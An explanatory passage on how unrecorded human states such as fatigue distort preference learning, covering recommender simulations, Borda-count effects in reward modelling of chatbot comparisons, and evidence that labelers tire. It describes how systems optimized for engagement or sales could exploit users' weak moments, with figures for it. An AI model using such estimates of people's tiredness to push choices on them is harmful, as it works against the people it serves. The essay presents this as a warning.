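A "less of this" button makes it easier for users to steer the algorithm, though clicking it is a small burden. If a click lowers the user's utility by 0.1 units and tempting content holds attention one and a half times as long, the number of interactions a user must look ahead to steer the algorithm falls from 3 to about 1.8. Someone who looks two interactions ahead could then steer it only with the button. If tiredness shortens people's planning, tired users need such a button most.

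### Knowing someone's weak moments

A model that separates a person's goals from their capacity also describes their weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that information about weaknesses is more dangerous than information about what people want. A system with information only about your irrationalities can achieve its objective without giving you anything in return, whereas it would have to offer you something you value if it had information only about your preferences.

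In one simulation, a service picks one video a day from 1,000 and scores a point if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that people value, such as its story, and five that merely hook them, such as cliffhangers. Users are more likely to finish a video that matches them on both kinds of feature, but benefit only from a match on the features they value. Watching also takes time they could have spent on something else.

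| System | Videos watched to the end | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everything, tries to be watched | about 77% | about −2.4 |
| Knows everything, picks what the user would prefer | about 46% | about +3 |

Among the systems optimized to get people to watch, one that started with information about people's weaknesses was worse for users at first than one that started with information about their preferences. As both systems learned more about the user, their results approached the one in the table's first row.

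Part of this result is built in, because the simulation assumes that hooks have no value to anyone. In the table, the system that served users well also knew their weaknesses, which suggests that a system's objective matters more than its knowledge. The danger still applies to a fatigue model. Suppose a shop offers something that gives the buyer 1 unit of benefit tonight but 3 units of harm tomorrow. A rested person buys it 12% of the time, while a tired person who doesn't think about tomorrow buys it 73% of the time and ends up 2 units worse off. A seller with a good estimate of when people are tired could make about six times as many sales by making the offer then, while an assistant with the same estimate could delay the offer until morning.

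Gorman and Armstrong recommend that systems learn people's values directly instead of learning their biases and working backward. This is hard to do when the person is tired, because the observer can't interpret evenings on the couch without some view of what tiredness does. A more practical precaution is to keep fatigue estimates away from any system that profits from the person's choices.

### Labelers whose state nobody recorded

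Developers who train chatbots on human comparisons face the same question about thousands of people at once. The record shows which answer a labeler preferred but usually not how long they had been working. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved what the standard method does with such data. Given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted model ranks the answers by their *Borda count*, a rule from the theory of voting:

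$$\text{BC}(a) = \text{average over all answers } b \text{ of } P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

The rule counts how often people prefer an answer and largely ignores how much they prefer it. Suppose 30% of judgments come from rested labelers, who favor answer A by 4 units, and 70% come from tired labelers, who favor answer B by 1 unit. On average A is better, by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 units. With β = 1, rested labelers choose A 98.2% of the time and tired ones 26.9% of the time, so the overall share is

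$$0.3 \times 0.982 + 0.7 \times 0.269 = 0.48$$

The model therefore ranks B first, and more labels of the same kind would only reinforce that ranking. In a similar example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college-advice chatbot come from well-off families and mildly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that matters a great deal to a minority.

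A hidden state doesn't do this damage if it adds the same kind of random error to every answer, because the ranking then still matches the average under mild conditions. Fatigue is therefore fairly harmless if it makes labelers equally careless about everything, but not if it makes them prefer shorter answers. Careless labelers can also be useful, since mistakes can reveal more than good decisions, as they did for the gym-goer. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses this to choose which person to ask, but its method requires knowing each person's consistency in advance, and nobody knows that for an unrecorded state.

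Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. If labelers make no random errors, are rested 30% of the time, and prefer A only when rested, A wins exactly 30% of the time, however strong their preferences are. If tired labelers favor B by 1 unit, A is better on average when rested labelers favor it by 4 units, but B is better by 0.4 when they favor A by only 1. Response times could supply some of the missing information if tired and rested labelers are equally careful.

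Even the claim that A is better on average depends on the assumption that a tired labeler's unit is equal to a rested one's. The tired labelers might instead favor B by 4 units and choose with a β of 0.25. They would make exactly the same choices, but B would then be better on average by 1.6 units. Adding up values across states requires a common scale, which the data don't provide.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which the model estimates a range of values for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on comparisons in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion each labeler had used. The answers themselves explained 0.53 of the variation in the combined data, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 in the separate sets, so the method detected that something was missing. Scoring each answer near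 the bottom of its range also helped with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. One version scored the harmful reply higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for the standard method. If some labelers were tired, a wide range would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show that tiredness was the cause or which labelers to believe.

Training can amplify small shifts in people's choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a hidden state that moves a choice from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the fitted difference in reward. Developers then train the chatbot to earn a high reward, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for departing from its starting behavior. In the ideal case, the added 0.12 multiplies the odds of producing the favored answer by exp(0.12/$\lambda$), which more than triples them when $\lambda$ = 0.1.

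### Evidence that labelers tire

The studies from 2025 and 2026 show that people's judgments are unstable, but they don't show that fatigue is the reason. People can also be inconsistent because they never had an opinion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. If every comparison were equally hard and nobody declared a tie, this would mean they chose their usual favorite about 80% of the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency is biased in particular directions. When they removed the least consistent labelers, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

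The project from the first section, in which three students labeled tweets, comes closest to recording decline directly. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* reports that their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but mostly before their agreement fell.

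The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labeled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The later batches were spread over more days, around tests and deadlines, so fatigue, outside pressure and drifting standards are hard to separate. (Near-perfect agreement within the same minute might also mean that the students sometimes talked to each other, although they were supposed to work independently.)

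Other evidence is weaker or points the other way. *SCOOTER* (2025) compared crowdworkers who rated images at different times of day and found mostly similar ratings, with larger differences in one experiment. Time of day is a poor measure of fatigue, because someone who starts at 9 p.m. may have just woken up. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) assigns labelers according to mood and fatigue, but the labelers are simulated. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues speculate that an experiment may have failed because training people to judge in a certain way and then moving them to a new task was "overly fatiguing".

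Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most evidence of strain comes from people who screen violent or abusive material, and that little concerns people who rank chatbot answers. They suggest using the timestamps already in many datasets to look for drift within work sessions. If the drift disappears after accounting for changes in topic, instructions and chatbot version, their hypothesis loses support.

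A developer could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning comparisons to the start or end of a shift. Reliably detecting a change from 50% to 53% would take about 4,400 independent judgments at each end. Labelers who share working conditions would need to provide more judgments. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 labelers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent labelers.

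### Whose tiredness should count?

If fatigue changes which answers labelers prefer, it is unclear whether to discard the judgments they make when tired. A tired labeler's preference for a shorter answer may be a good guide to what people want at the end of their own working day. But it is a poor guide to what anyone wants if the labeler only wanted to avoid the effort of reading the longer answer and would have learned something from it.

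Averaging over states makes more sense here than it did for the gym-goer, but the proportions should come from the people who will use the chatbot. In the example above, 70% of the labelers were tired. If only 30% of users are tired when they read the answers, and the units are comparable, A is better for them by 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5 units, instead of the 0.5 units calculated from the labelers' proportions. A developer who had recorded the labelers' state could reweight their judgments to match the proportions among users. The developer could also train the chatbot to give tired users the answers that tired people prefer, but the chatbot would then have to estimate when each user is tired, which is information a seller would also want.
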